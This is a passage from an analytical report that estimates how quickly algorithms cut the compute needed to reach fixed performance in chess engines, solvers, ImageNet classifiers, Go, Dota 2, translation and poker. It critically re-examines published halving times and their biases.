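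The period studied matters because hardware didn't improve at a constant rate. Hyatt's thousandfold speedup over 15 years means speed doubled every 18 months, while hippke's processors doubled in speed only every 32 months between 2013 and 2021. A study that ends in 2010 will therefore tend to find a larger role for hardware than one that starts in 2013, even if programmers improved their engines equally fast.

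Hippke offers another explanation for why the length of the period matters. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so its share of the gain should shrink over longer periods, from about 50% over 10 years to 22% over 25. But the 50% is compute's gain divided by the software gap alone, while the 22% is its gain divided by the total. If both are divided by the total, compute's share falls only from about 33% to 23%.

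### Compute that the match leaves out

An equal-strength match measures only the compute an engine uses during the game. Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions, in August 2020, and *Estimating Idea Production* shows a sudden jump in Stockfish's efficiency that year. Stockfish 13 therefore has a trained evaluator that Stockfish 3 lacks, and neither the 32-fold nor the 800-fold ratio includes the compute used to train it. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 over later versions because he wanted to exclude anything that programmers could not have afforded to compute in the old engine's day.

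A commenter on Christiano's question says that KataGo, an open-source Go engine with a neural network, reaches about 2300 Elo on the Online Go Server while examining a single continuation per move on one processor core. The commenter adds that older engines can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. Comparing only search compute would put the software gain close to infinite, although much of the computation had moved into training.

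Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), measured how much search a given amount of training replaces. He used Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself with the help of a search. On the 9×9 board he then varied the amount of search during play from 1 position to 512, where training had always used 64. The results fit a simple formula, with logarithms to base 10:

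log(search compute) = −1.2 × log(training compute) + 0.004 × Elo + 29

At a fixed Elo rating, ten times more training compute cuts the search compute a player needs by a factor of about 15. This continues until the player examines only one position. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation for the near-even trade is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

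If the same exchange rate held in chess, a team that increased its training compute tenfold over eight years would need about 15 times less search compute to reach a given strength, without any better algorithm. Matching engines at equal strength would then give a halving time of about 25 months. The formula also implies that ten times more search adds about 250 Elo points in Hex, close to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for chess. This is weak evidence that the trade-off might be similar in the two games, and Jones warns that the smooth scaling he saw could be peculiar to Hex, with its simple rules. No comparable measurement exists for NNUE, which is much smaller than the networks in engines like Leela, so the size of the correction for Stockfish is unknown.

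Engine developers also use compute to test their changes. After a change to the code, the Stockfish team plays thousands of quick games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. *Estimating Idea Production* uses the number of these tests to measure research effort. Choosing the changes that win those games is a form of tuning, and the compute it uses isn't counted in the match either.

Leaving out stored knowledge matters less. Hippke switched off opening books and endgame databases, which list the correct result for every position with few pieces left. The largest endgame databases take up 140 terabytes, and hippke estimates that they add only about 50 points.

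### The same test for solvers

Researchers have run similar experiments on programs that solve logic and optimization problems. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003, running on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz processor, with three solvers from 2016 to 2019, running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem, and the researchers chose problems that were challenging but not hopeless for the old solvers or the old computer. The old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer solved about the same number of problems, which is the result Ho and colleagues cite.

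The tie doesn't give a compute ratio, because the score is the number of problems solved before time runs out. Converting the tie into a ratio requires knowing how much faster one computer was than the other. If it was 20 times faster, for instance, the halving time would be about 56 months. According to the paper, no practical comparison of this kind can be complete, since another choice of solvers or problems could change the outcome.

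Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured speed by running new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. Their results are the source of the 9-fold and 50-fold algorithmic speedups that Ho and colleagues cite. Erdil and Besiroglu report that hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period.

| Source of the speedup, 2001 to 2020 | Factor | Halving or doubling time |
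|---|---|---|
| Linear programming algorithms | 9 | 72 months |
| Computer hardware | 20 | 53 months |
| Mixed integer programming algorithms | 50 | 40 months |

Hardware improved far more slowly in this comparison than Moore's law would suggest, so software could match or beat it with halving times of several years. Describing software as "as important as hardware" therefore implies a much slower rate of software progress here than in Hyatt's comparison.

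Hardware and algorithms together made mixed integer programming about 1,000 times faster, which is at the bottom of the range of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s given in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a much larger speedup for software alone, 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015. That is a halving time of about 15 months, versus 40 months in the later comparison. Improvements may have been easier to find in the early 1990s, but the choice of problems probably matters too. The later comparison leaves out much of the progress on the hardest problems, just as a chess match at 1995 strength doesn't show what new engines can do with modern compute.

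## ImageNet classifiers retrained to a fixed accuracy

Neural networks allow something close to an equal-strength match. A researcher trains old and new networks from scratch and compares how much training compute each has used when it reaches the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs, a score that researchers call top-5 accuracy. (Top-1 accuracy counts only the single best guess.)

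### Counting the compute

For most networks, Hernandez and Brown used the open-source versions that come with PyTorch, a standard software library, and kept its suggested settings. They trained each one for 90 epochs, or full passes through the photographs, and noted how many epochs it took to match AlexNet. The compute is then:

FLOP per photograph × photographs per epoch × epochs needed

AlexNet uses 0.77 billion FLOP per photograph and needs all 90 epochs, which comes to 8.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP over the training set. The published total is three times as large, 2.7 × 10¹⁷. The rest is evidently the compute for correcting the network after it processes each photograph, which takes about twice as much compute as the processing. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same factor of three, which cancels out when comparing networks. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, uses 0.39 billion FLOP per photograph and needs 4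 epochs, so its total is 44 times smaller than AlexNet's.

The table lists the six networks that each needed less compute than all earlier ones.

| Network | Epochs needed | Total reduction in compute | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in compute per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet | 24 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
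| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

The sources of the compute savings changed over time. ShuffleNet needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet, but each epoch took about a fourteenth of the compute. The record holders of 2017 and 2018 needed more epochs than GoogLeNet.

Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to several ideas:

- batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers
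- residual connections, which let a layer pass its input straight through
- sparser layers with fewer connections
- better matching of a network's size to the target
- automated search for network designs

The estimates of how much each source contributed to the efficiency gain are rough because only a few controlled tests were run. The 1.8-fold gain attributed to automated search is EfficientNet's advantage over ShuffleNet v2. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 2015 network built for higher accuracy, made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy.

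Hernandez and Brown relied on Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's designers, for its results rather than retraining it themselves. Tan sent them points from its learning curves and reran it with a shorter warm-up. The last point in the series therefore comes from a different training setup. It is also sensitive to rounding because the method counts whole epochs. If EfficientNet had needed five epochs instead of four, the total reduction would be about 35-fold. That reduction doesn't account for the compute used to search for EfficientNet's design.

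### From 44-fold to 16 months

A 44-fold reduction is about 5.5 halvings. Hernandez and Brown's abstract gives the period as seven years, which makes the halving time 15.4 months, but their results table lists six years, which would make it 13.2. Seven years is right, because OpenAI, where both researchers worked, dates AlexNet to June 1, 2012 and EfficientNet to May 28, 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six records gives 15.8 months, which is probably where the published figure of 16 months comes from.

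The pace varied widely around the 16-month average. The table shows the halving time between each pair of consecutive records, calculated with the same formula and dates.

| New record | Months since the last record | Further reduction | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 28 | 4.3 | 13 months |
| MobileNet | 31 | 2.6 | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 12 | 1.2 | 47 months |
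| EfficientNet-b0 | 11 | 1.8 | 13 months |

Counting the gap from AlexNet to GoogLeNet as two years would give a doubling time of 11 months instead of 13. No network set an efficiency record in the 31 months before MobileNet, although ResNet, DenseNet and several other well-known designs appeared then. ResNet-50, which was designed for higher accuracy, also matched AlexNet in 8 epochs, but it used nearly twice as much compute per image as GoogLeNet.

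The overall rate doesn't depend much on EfficientNet. Without it, the series ends with ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold reduction in 2018, and the halving time is 15.7 months.

### Settings that change the result

The learning rate controls how far each batch of photographs shifts a network's internal settings. In the standard training schedule, it falls tenfold every 30 epochs. Hernandez and Brown noticed that many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just after the first drop. When they replaced the sudden drops with a gradual decline, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, while final accuracy hardly changed.

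The smoother learning-rate schedule has a large effect for what "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" calls a minimal adjustment. If it accounts for a factor of two to four in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, the standard recipe would have shown a gain of only 6- to 12-fold by 2018, a halving time of 20 to 28 months. A better schedule is a real improvement in algorithms, but every network trained for the paper used it except AlexNet, which kept the schedule from its original paper. If AlexNet would also have learned faster with a smooth schedule, the comparison credits the newer designs with a gain that had little to do with their design.

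AlexNet also trained for longer than it needed to. After 62 of its 90 epochs, it had reached 78.8% accuracy, only 0.3 points below its final result. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. A 30-fold gain over seven years gives a halving time of 17 months instead of 15.4.

Other choices make progress look slower than it was. AlexNet's designers tuned their network for its 79.1% accuracy. The later networks were designed for higher accuracy and would probably have reached 79.1% sooner with some tuning. The AlexNet code also appears to start from better initial settings than the 2012 original. The count leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips.

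Because the gain is measured over seven years, these errors have only a modest effect on the halving time. If the true gain were half as large, the halving time would be 19 months, and if it were twice as large, 13 months.

### Does the accuracy threshold matter?

Hernandez and Brown got their 17-month doubling time by repeating the calculation at 92.9% top-5 accuracy, the level of ResNet-50. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of EfficientNet-b0, reached that accuracy in 71 epochs, which they report as a tenfold reduction in compute. They had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the accuracy level they picked, and were surprised that the result was so close to 16 months.

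The published numbers don't reproduce the 17-month halving time. The table's tenfold reduction over four years gives 14.4 months. Counting from January 2015, OpenAI's date for ResNet-50, gives 15.8 months, and counting from that December, when the ResNet-50 paper came out, gives 12.5. The compute figures OpenAI lists for the two networks differ by a factor of 23 instead of 10, which gives a halving time of 12 months from January and 9 from December. All five estimates are shorter than 17 months, and most are well below the 15 or 16 months at AlexNet's level.

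The halving time for inference compute was also shorter at ResNet-50's level (13 months) than at AlexNet's (15 months), though the difference was smaller. The two thresholds therefore agree less closely than they appear to, and progress was probably somewhat faster at the harder one.

Two of the networks that Hernandez and Brown trained illustrate Erdil and Besiroglu's objection to easy thresholds. GoogLeNet needed only about half of ResNet-50's compute to match AlexNet's accuracy, but it levelled off at 88.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 92.8%, so which of the two is more efficient depends on the threshold. GoogLeNet beat AlexNet at every amount of compute, so for that pair, and some others, the threshold changes only the size of the gain.

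The 7.7 and 0.67 months that Erdil and Besiroglu got from their statistical model are the two ends of a series of five estimates.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

They conclude that the choice of threshold can change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten, but nearly all of that comes from the last row. The halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84%, then by a factor of eight between 84% and 88%. They report that the best recent networks trained without extra data reach about 87%, so the last row estimates how much compute older methods would need to slightly exceed the accuracy of those networks. They warn that their model may not hold far outside the data behind it, and it is most likely to fail in this row.

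The model also gives a doubling time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, close to AlexNet's 63% or so. Hernandez and Brown measured 16 months, about twice as long, so their easy threshold can't be the main reason their figure is so much longer than the model's overall estimate of nine months.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy replaced a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits with a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network. With the same compute, the Vision Transformer performed poorly. Retraining every classifier to AlexNet's accuracy would likewise miss much of what such designs offer at their intended scale.

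### The gain before AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown's series leaves out the gains that first made a capability possible, which they think probably account for more of the progress than the savings they measured. They believe that matching AlexNet by scaling up earlier methods would have taken much more compute than AlexNet used, but they didn't try to estimate how much more.

They argue that the missing part is large by comparing workable methods with brute-force search. Far enough back, the only way to solve a problem is to try every possibility, and any workable method uses astronomically less compute than that. Most of the total saving on a task therefore comes before anyone first succeeds at it. They take this as some support for the idea that efficiency often improves faster before the first success than afterwards.

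The compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain in training efficiency covers roughly the same years. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. They think 25 is probably too low for the tasks that the largest experiments tackled, and suggest that new capabilities could be worth another factor of 100 or more.

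The brute-force argument is convincing about the size of the missing gain but not about its speed, since a huge saving spread over several decades could still mean a long halving time. There is little direct evidence from before 2012. In another part of his experiment, Karpathy added modern training techniques to the 1989 network without giving it more compute or data, and its error rate fell by more than half. Calculating a halving time from this result would require knowing how much compute the original network would have needed to reach the same error rate.

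Hernandez and Brown suggest using scaling laws to estimate what older methods would have needed. This would fill the gap with extrapolation, which can be very unreliable near the limit of what a method can reach, as the 88% row above shows.

### Evidence since 2019

Hardly anyone has continued the series. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) was a public list of records for both accuracy levels, and anyone could submit a result that beat them using only ImageNet photographs. When OpenAI last updated the list, in June 2020, EfficientNet held both records. Researchers who need an ImageNet rate in 2026 still use the old estimates. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* bases one of its scenarios on the 16-month figure, and Tadepalli uses the nine-month fitted estimate.

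A later contest, run by the research project Stanford DAWN, invited people to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy as quickly or as cheaply as they could. DAWN's own first entry, in October 2017, cost $2,323. By March 2020 a team at Alibaba Cloud had done it for $7.43, so the cost had halved every three and a half months on average. Newer chips and lower prices account for part of this, and most entrants trained some version of ResNet-50, so few of the savings came from new network designs.

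Three entries allow a cleaner comparison because they all trained ResNet-50 on the same type of rented machine, with eight V100 graphics processors (GPUs). Training time fell from 14 hours 38 minutes in January 2018 to 2 hours 57 minutes in April, and to 1 hour 45 minutes in February 2019. That is an 8.4-fold speedup in 13 months, or a halving time of about four months. Some of the speedup may reflect less arithmetic, but much of it probably came from keeping the GPUs busy, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Loading images faster, for example, saves time without removing any of the network's arithmetic. With the data-loading software in *FFCV* (2023), ResNet-50 reached 75% top-1 accuracy in 20 minutes on one machine.

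The fastest runs are even less informative about efficiency. Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues (2019), in *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, trained ResNet-50 to 75.08% top-1 accuracy in 74.7 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. That run used about 42 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for the February 2019 run on eight GPUs. The accuracy targets differed, but the faster run clearly used more computing.

The size of a claimed speedup also depends on the baseline. In *Blazingly Fast Computer Vision Training with the Mosaic ResNet and Composer*, Leavitt, Yuen and Crawford claim a sevenfold speedup, with ResNet-50 reaching its benchmark accuracy in 27 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. A companion post from Databricks compares a similar recipe with a well-tuned competitor, NVIDIA's entry in the industry contest MLPerf. The recipe reached 75.9% accuracy in 23.8 minutes, 17% less time than the 28.7 minutes NVIDIA's entry took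 on the same hardware.

An earlier version of MLPerf, described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, included training ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 75.9% accuracy, but the seven tests that NVIDIA lists for version 5.0 include no image classification. Some ImageNet speed runs, such as *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (Bhanded, 2025), now train image generators instead of classifiers, so their scores can't extend a series based on classification accuracy.

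A few recent studies still train classifiers to a fixed accuracy, mostly to test small changes to the training procedure. *NysAct* (2025) presents a new optimizer, the rule for updating a network's settings. With it, the image network DeiT-S reached 68% top-1 accuracy in 119 epochs, compared with 144 for plain stochastic gradient descent, the method Hernandez and Brown used. Each epoch takes more arithmetic with the new optimizer, so the saving in compute is smaller than the 17% drop in epochs. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a better way of mirroring training images, which cut training time by up to about 25% in most tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The method also helped on ImageNet wherever mirroring itself helped.

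The most careful of these tests is AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition in which 10 teams submitted training algorithms to run on identical hardware. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that on a Vision Transformer the winning entry reached the target in 43% of the time allowed, while a standard optimizer needed 91%. That is a 2.1-fold speedup, but it doesn't give a halving time because the competition compared methods side by side. On ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it used 97% of the time allowed. Several others, including the standard optimizer and the overall winner, reached the target accuracy in some runs and fell just short in the rest, so their score for ResNet-50 was infinite.

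## Pairs of landmark systems in Go, Dota 2, poker and translation

Researchers can retrain old ImageNet networks because one machine can train a classifier in hours. Few groups could repeat the largest game-playing runs, which used thousands of processors for days or months. Researchers instead estimate the training compute of two published systems with about equal performance and compare the totals. If the newer system ended up stronger, they try to count only the compute it used to match the older one.

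### Four pairs from 2014 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown made four of these comparisons alongside their ImageNet series. Two are in English-to-French translation, measured by BLEU, a score for how closely a system's output matches human translations. The other two are in Go and Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base.

| Older system | Newer system | Older system's compute | Newer system's compute at the same level | Reduction | Time apart | Halving time |
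|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq (translation) | Transformer, small version | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20% of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT (translation) | Transformer, large version | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 68% of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | AlphaZero | 4.4 times AlphaZero's full run | 56% of AlphaZero's full run | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Rerun | 770 petaflop/s-days | 150 petaflop/s-days | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

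The percentages show how far into its training the newer system drew level. The small Transformer matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through, so the reduction is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 61. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which makes the reduction 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000, or about 8. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

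Translation is a useful control because it isn't a game. The halving time from GNMT to the Transformer is four months, the same as for the Go pair, and even the translation pair spanning three years gives six months. These halving times are all far shorter than the 16 months for ImageNet. The four-month figure for Go is therefore weak evidence that games improve faster than other tasks, since translation improved just as fast over a short interval.

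The newer design in both translation rows is also the Transformer, so they mostly show one improvement at two levels of quality. In OpenAI's list, the Transformer matched GNMT's BLEU score of 39.92 with 181 teraflop/s-days of compute. Seq2Seq had used 465 teraflop/s-days to reach a lower score of 34.8, and it needed an ensemble, several networks whose outputs are combined.

The time gaps are rough too. OpenAI's list puts GNMT and the Transformer a year apart, but the papers came out in September 2016 and June 2017, which would make the halving time less than three months. The Go pair is even more sensitive to which publication date is used. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero and reported that it beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The one-year gap in the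 table fits AlphaZero's journal article, published at the end of 2018. If the gap ends at the preprint, the three halvings took seven weeks, or about 16 days each.

It is also unclear whether the two Go systems are similar in strength. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days, and Hernandez and Brown don't specify which version their 4.4-fold figure refers to. If the compute came from the longer run and the strength from the shorter one, the eightfold reduction is too large.

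### What the Dota 2 rerun saved

In April 2019 OpenAI Five became the first program to beat the world champions of an esport. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it by self-play from June 2018 to April 2019. During those ten months the game's publisher kept changing the rules, and the team kept adding game mechanics and redesigning the network. Restarting after each change would have cost too much. Instead, more than twenty times, the team used a method it called surgery, which converted the old network into one of the new shape that played equally well, and then continued training.

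After the championship match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final versions of the game, network and settings. Rerun used about a fifth as much training compute as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

OpenAI Five and Rerun both learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, and Rerun saved compute by skipping ten months of changes and dead ends. Berner and colleagues point out that nobody could have run Rerun at the start, because its design depended on what the team had learned from OpenAI Five. Hernandez and Brown likewise concede that part of the extra compute, which is hard to measure, went on adapting to a changing game. The 25-day figure therefore mostly reflects the extra compute used to work out a design while training it.

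Some of the saving may also come from training at a smaller scale. Berner and colleagues tested how training speed depends on batch size, the amount of game experience behind each update to the network. A batch eight times larger reached the same skill only 2.5 times sooner, so it used about three times as much compute. OpenAI Five trained at one to about three times Rerun's scale, which made training faster but somewhat less efficient. But the experiment covers only early training, and Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches help more later in training.

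In one respect, however, the fivefold reduction in compute is an underestimate, because it doesn't compare the systems at equal strength. Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five corresponds to a lead of nearly 700 Elo points, so it must have matched OpenAI Five well before it had used all 150 petaflop/s-days.

The choice of dates affects the halving time more. A two-month gap matches the 60 days between the championship match and June 12, when Rerun finished. OpenAI's summary gives three months, which would make the halving time about 39 days. But the team found the improvements while training OpenAI Five, so it makes more sense to measure from the start of one run to the start of the other. That gap is ten and a half months, which gives a halving time of about four and a half months, close to the figures for Go and GNMT.

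### Why short pairs look fast

OpenAI compares AI research to the "tick-tock" cycle of the chip industry. Reaching a new capability takes a lot of compute, and refined versions then reach it with much less. A pair that starts with the first system and ends with its refinement covers only the phase in which compute falls, not the compute-heavy phase before it.

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a task every 16 months, as on ImageNet, and the first system to succeed uses five times as much compute as the methods of its time required. A well-run system a year later would need 8.4 times less compute, a factor of 5 from removing the waste and 1.7 from better methods. The formula would then give a halving time of 3.9 months. Seven years after the first system, the reduction would be 190-fold and the estimated halving time 11 months, which is much closer to 16 but still too short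 because of the one-off saving.

The choice of pairs adds to this bias, as with the hand-picked SAT problems in Grace's survey. A follow-up that used as much compute as the original would probably not have been included in a table of efficiency gains. The ImageNet series is less affected.

Hernandez and Brown caution that their Go and Dota 2 results each cover a short period and come mostly from one research group rather than a large community, so they consider the rates to belong to a different regime from those for images and translation. They also point out that both games would still outpace ImageNet if efficiency improved only threefold in Go and fivefold in Dota 2 over the next five years. For Go, that would make a 24-fold gain over six years, or a halving time just under 16 months. By the same arithmetic, Dota 2 would need only about a threefold improvement rather than fivefold.

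That is a fair reason to expect games to stay ahead only if the initial gains were real algorithmic progress. If most of the fivefold saving in Dota 2 came from avoiding rework, the game had no head start. The four-month doubling pace in Go would be much harder to sustain, since five more years of it would cut compute by a further factor of about 33,000.

### KataGo and the Go series after AlphaZero

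Go has the best data for a longer series because several groups rebuilt AlphaZero and published their networks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the most efficient of these, KataGo, which started from random play and used no human games. The paper compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo trained on about 27 V100s for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, roughly 50 times less.

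The evidence of equal strength is better for this pair than for the AlphaZero pair. Wu played three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF OpenGo on the 19×19 board. KataGo won by 69 Elo points when both programs examined 1,600 positions a move, and by 81 and 96 points when both had the same time. The final networks were the same size, so KataGo's advantage didn't come from a bigger network or a deeper search. Because KataGo was slightly stronger, the 50-fold figure is, if anything, slightly low for a comparison at equal strength.

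Wu also estimated compute independently of hardware, by counting the positions each program's network evaluated during self-play and weighting them by the network's size. He had to estimate ELF OpenGo's count from its average game length, with a rough discount for repeated positions, but the ratio was again about 50.

Wu's estimate that KataGo was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, which volunteers trained over several years, is much rougher. Some of Leela Zero's training data is no longer public, its early training had bugs, and it learned partly from games by ELF OpenGo's networks, whose compute he didn't count. Its final network was also twice as deep as KataGo's, which inflated its rating in games where both programs searched the same number of positions.

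To find where the saving came from, Wu removed one improvement at a time and trained for about two days. The table lists the extra training each removal required.

| Improvement | How it works | Extra training without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the depth of search | The program searches deeply on a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest, so it finishes more games | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration | The program tries unlikely moves, then removes the failures from its training data | 1.25 times |
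| Global pooling | Each part of the network receives a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | The network learns who will own each point, not just who wins | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs | The program feeds in features such as ladders, a common capturing sequence | 1.55 times |

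Together, the factors multiply to 9.1. The first four, which might help in other games, contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two specific to Go contribute 2.6. That leaves a factor of more than five of the 50-fold gain unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended, and attributes some of the rest to engineering. KataGo also began with a tiny network and enlarged it in stages. Evaluating a position took about 24 times less compute with the first network than with the last, and the two-day tests don't isolate this saving. Later descriptions sometimes exaggerate the total. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's gain over earlier work such as ELF OpenGo at several orders of magnitude, but a factor of 50 is less than two orders of magnitude.

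The 50-fold reduction doesn't translate into a sensible halving time. The papers on ELF OpenGo and KataGo came out within weeks of each other, so the formula would give a few days at most. Counting from AlphaZero's preprint, which came out about 15 months before KataGo's paper, gives 2.6 months, but this assumes ELF OpenGo was as efficient and as strong as AlphaZero, the system it copied. Nobody outside DeepMind could play AlphaZero to check its strength, and its 41 years of training time were on a different kind of chip, Google's TPU. Multiplying AlphaZero's eightfold gain by KataGo's 50-fold gain would combine two ratios that don't share a measure of strength.

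KataGo's later networks don't extend the series either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that the latest networks at the time had used more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, compared with 513 for the 2019 run. They were also stronger, so the 29-fold increase reflects the compute used to gain extra strength. To add a point at fixed strength, we would need to know how much compute a later run had used when it overtook the 2019 network.

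Researchers have continued to improve on these training methods, but mostly in smaller or different games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) presents Go-Exploit, which starts self-play games from stored positions. In Connect Four, it learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero with KataGo's way of choosing starting positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for saving compute, but warns that its techniques may not suit chess, because a Go program gains from finishing more of its long games, while a chess program may gain more from searching more positions. Go has a halving time of around 24 months for the decades before 2013 and a few pairs of systems from 2017 to 2019 that show very fast gains, but no long series at fixed strength that includes both periods.

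### Solving limit poker

No one appears to have published a halving time for poker. The main difficulty is that few pairs of programs reached the same level with different amounts of compute, because programs improved by playing larger versions of the game or by playing better.

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a program can't simply look for the best move. It has to mix its actions, bluffing some of the time, so that no opponent can take advantage of its strategy. Such a strategy is called a Nash equilibrium. Researchers measure how far a program is from a Nash equilibrium by its exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent would win from it per hand. They give this amount in mbb, or thousandths of the big blind (the larger of the two forced bets).

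The standard method for finding these strategies is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself many times. At every decision point, it tracks a regret for each action, which is the total extra amount it would have won by always choosing that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are −5 for folding, 10 for calling and 30 for raising, the program calls 25% of the time and raises 75% of the time. With two players, the average of its strategies over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

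In 2014 a variant called CFR+ made this much faster, mainly by resetting negative regret totals to zero. Suppose folding has built up a regret of −100 and now starts to gain 10 points a round. Ordinary CFR needs more than ten rounds before it starts folding, but CFR+ needs only one. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy and updates the two players in turn.

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) reports more than a tenfold improvement in the time to converge. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) gives a similar figure of at least tenfold in many cases. If CFR+ needed a tenth of the compute of the original 2007 method, the halving time would be 25 months, and a larger gain would make it shorter. That is close to the old estimates for chess and Go, but it comes from a single pair of algorithms. It also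 leaves out the versions of CFR developed in between, which sampled parts of the game to save time.

The factor of ten also depends on the accuracy required. CFR's error is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and at exactly that rate, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. CFR+ has the same guarantee, but in many games it converges faster than one over the number of rounds, so halving the error takes less than twice as many. The advantage of CFR+ grows as the target gets stricter. ImageNet thresholds close to the best accuracy anyone has reached have a similar effect.

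CFR+ made it possible to build Cepheus, which essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, poker with fixed bet sizes. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, report that the computation took 900 core-years (about 8 million core-hours) on 4,800 processors over 68 days. Its strategy loses less than 1 mbb (a thousandth of a big blind) per hand to a perfect opponent, so little that a lifetime of play couldn't reliably distinguish it from an exact solution.

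Cepheus has no older system to compare it with. Even with equivalent hands removed, limit hold'em has over 10¹³ decision points, a thousand times more than any hidden-information game that researchers had solved before. Tammelin and colleagues considered solving it infeasible with earlier versions of CFR. Memory was part of the obstacle, since the values would have filled 262 tebibytes. Compression cut that to 10.9 tebibytes, a 24-fold saving that a count of arithmetic operations would not include.

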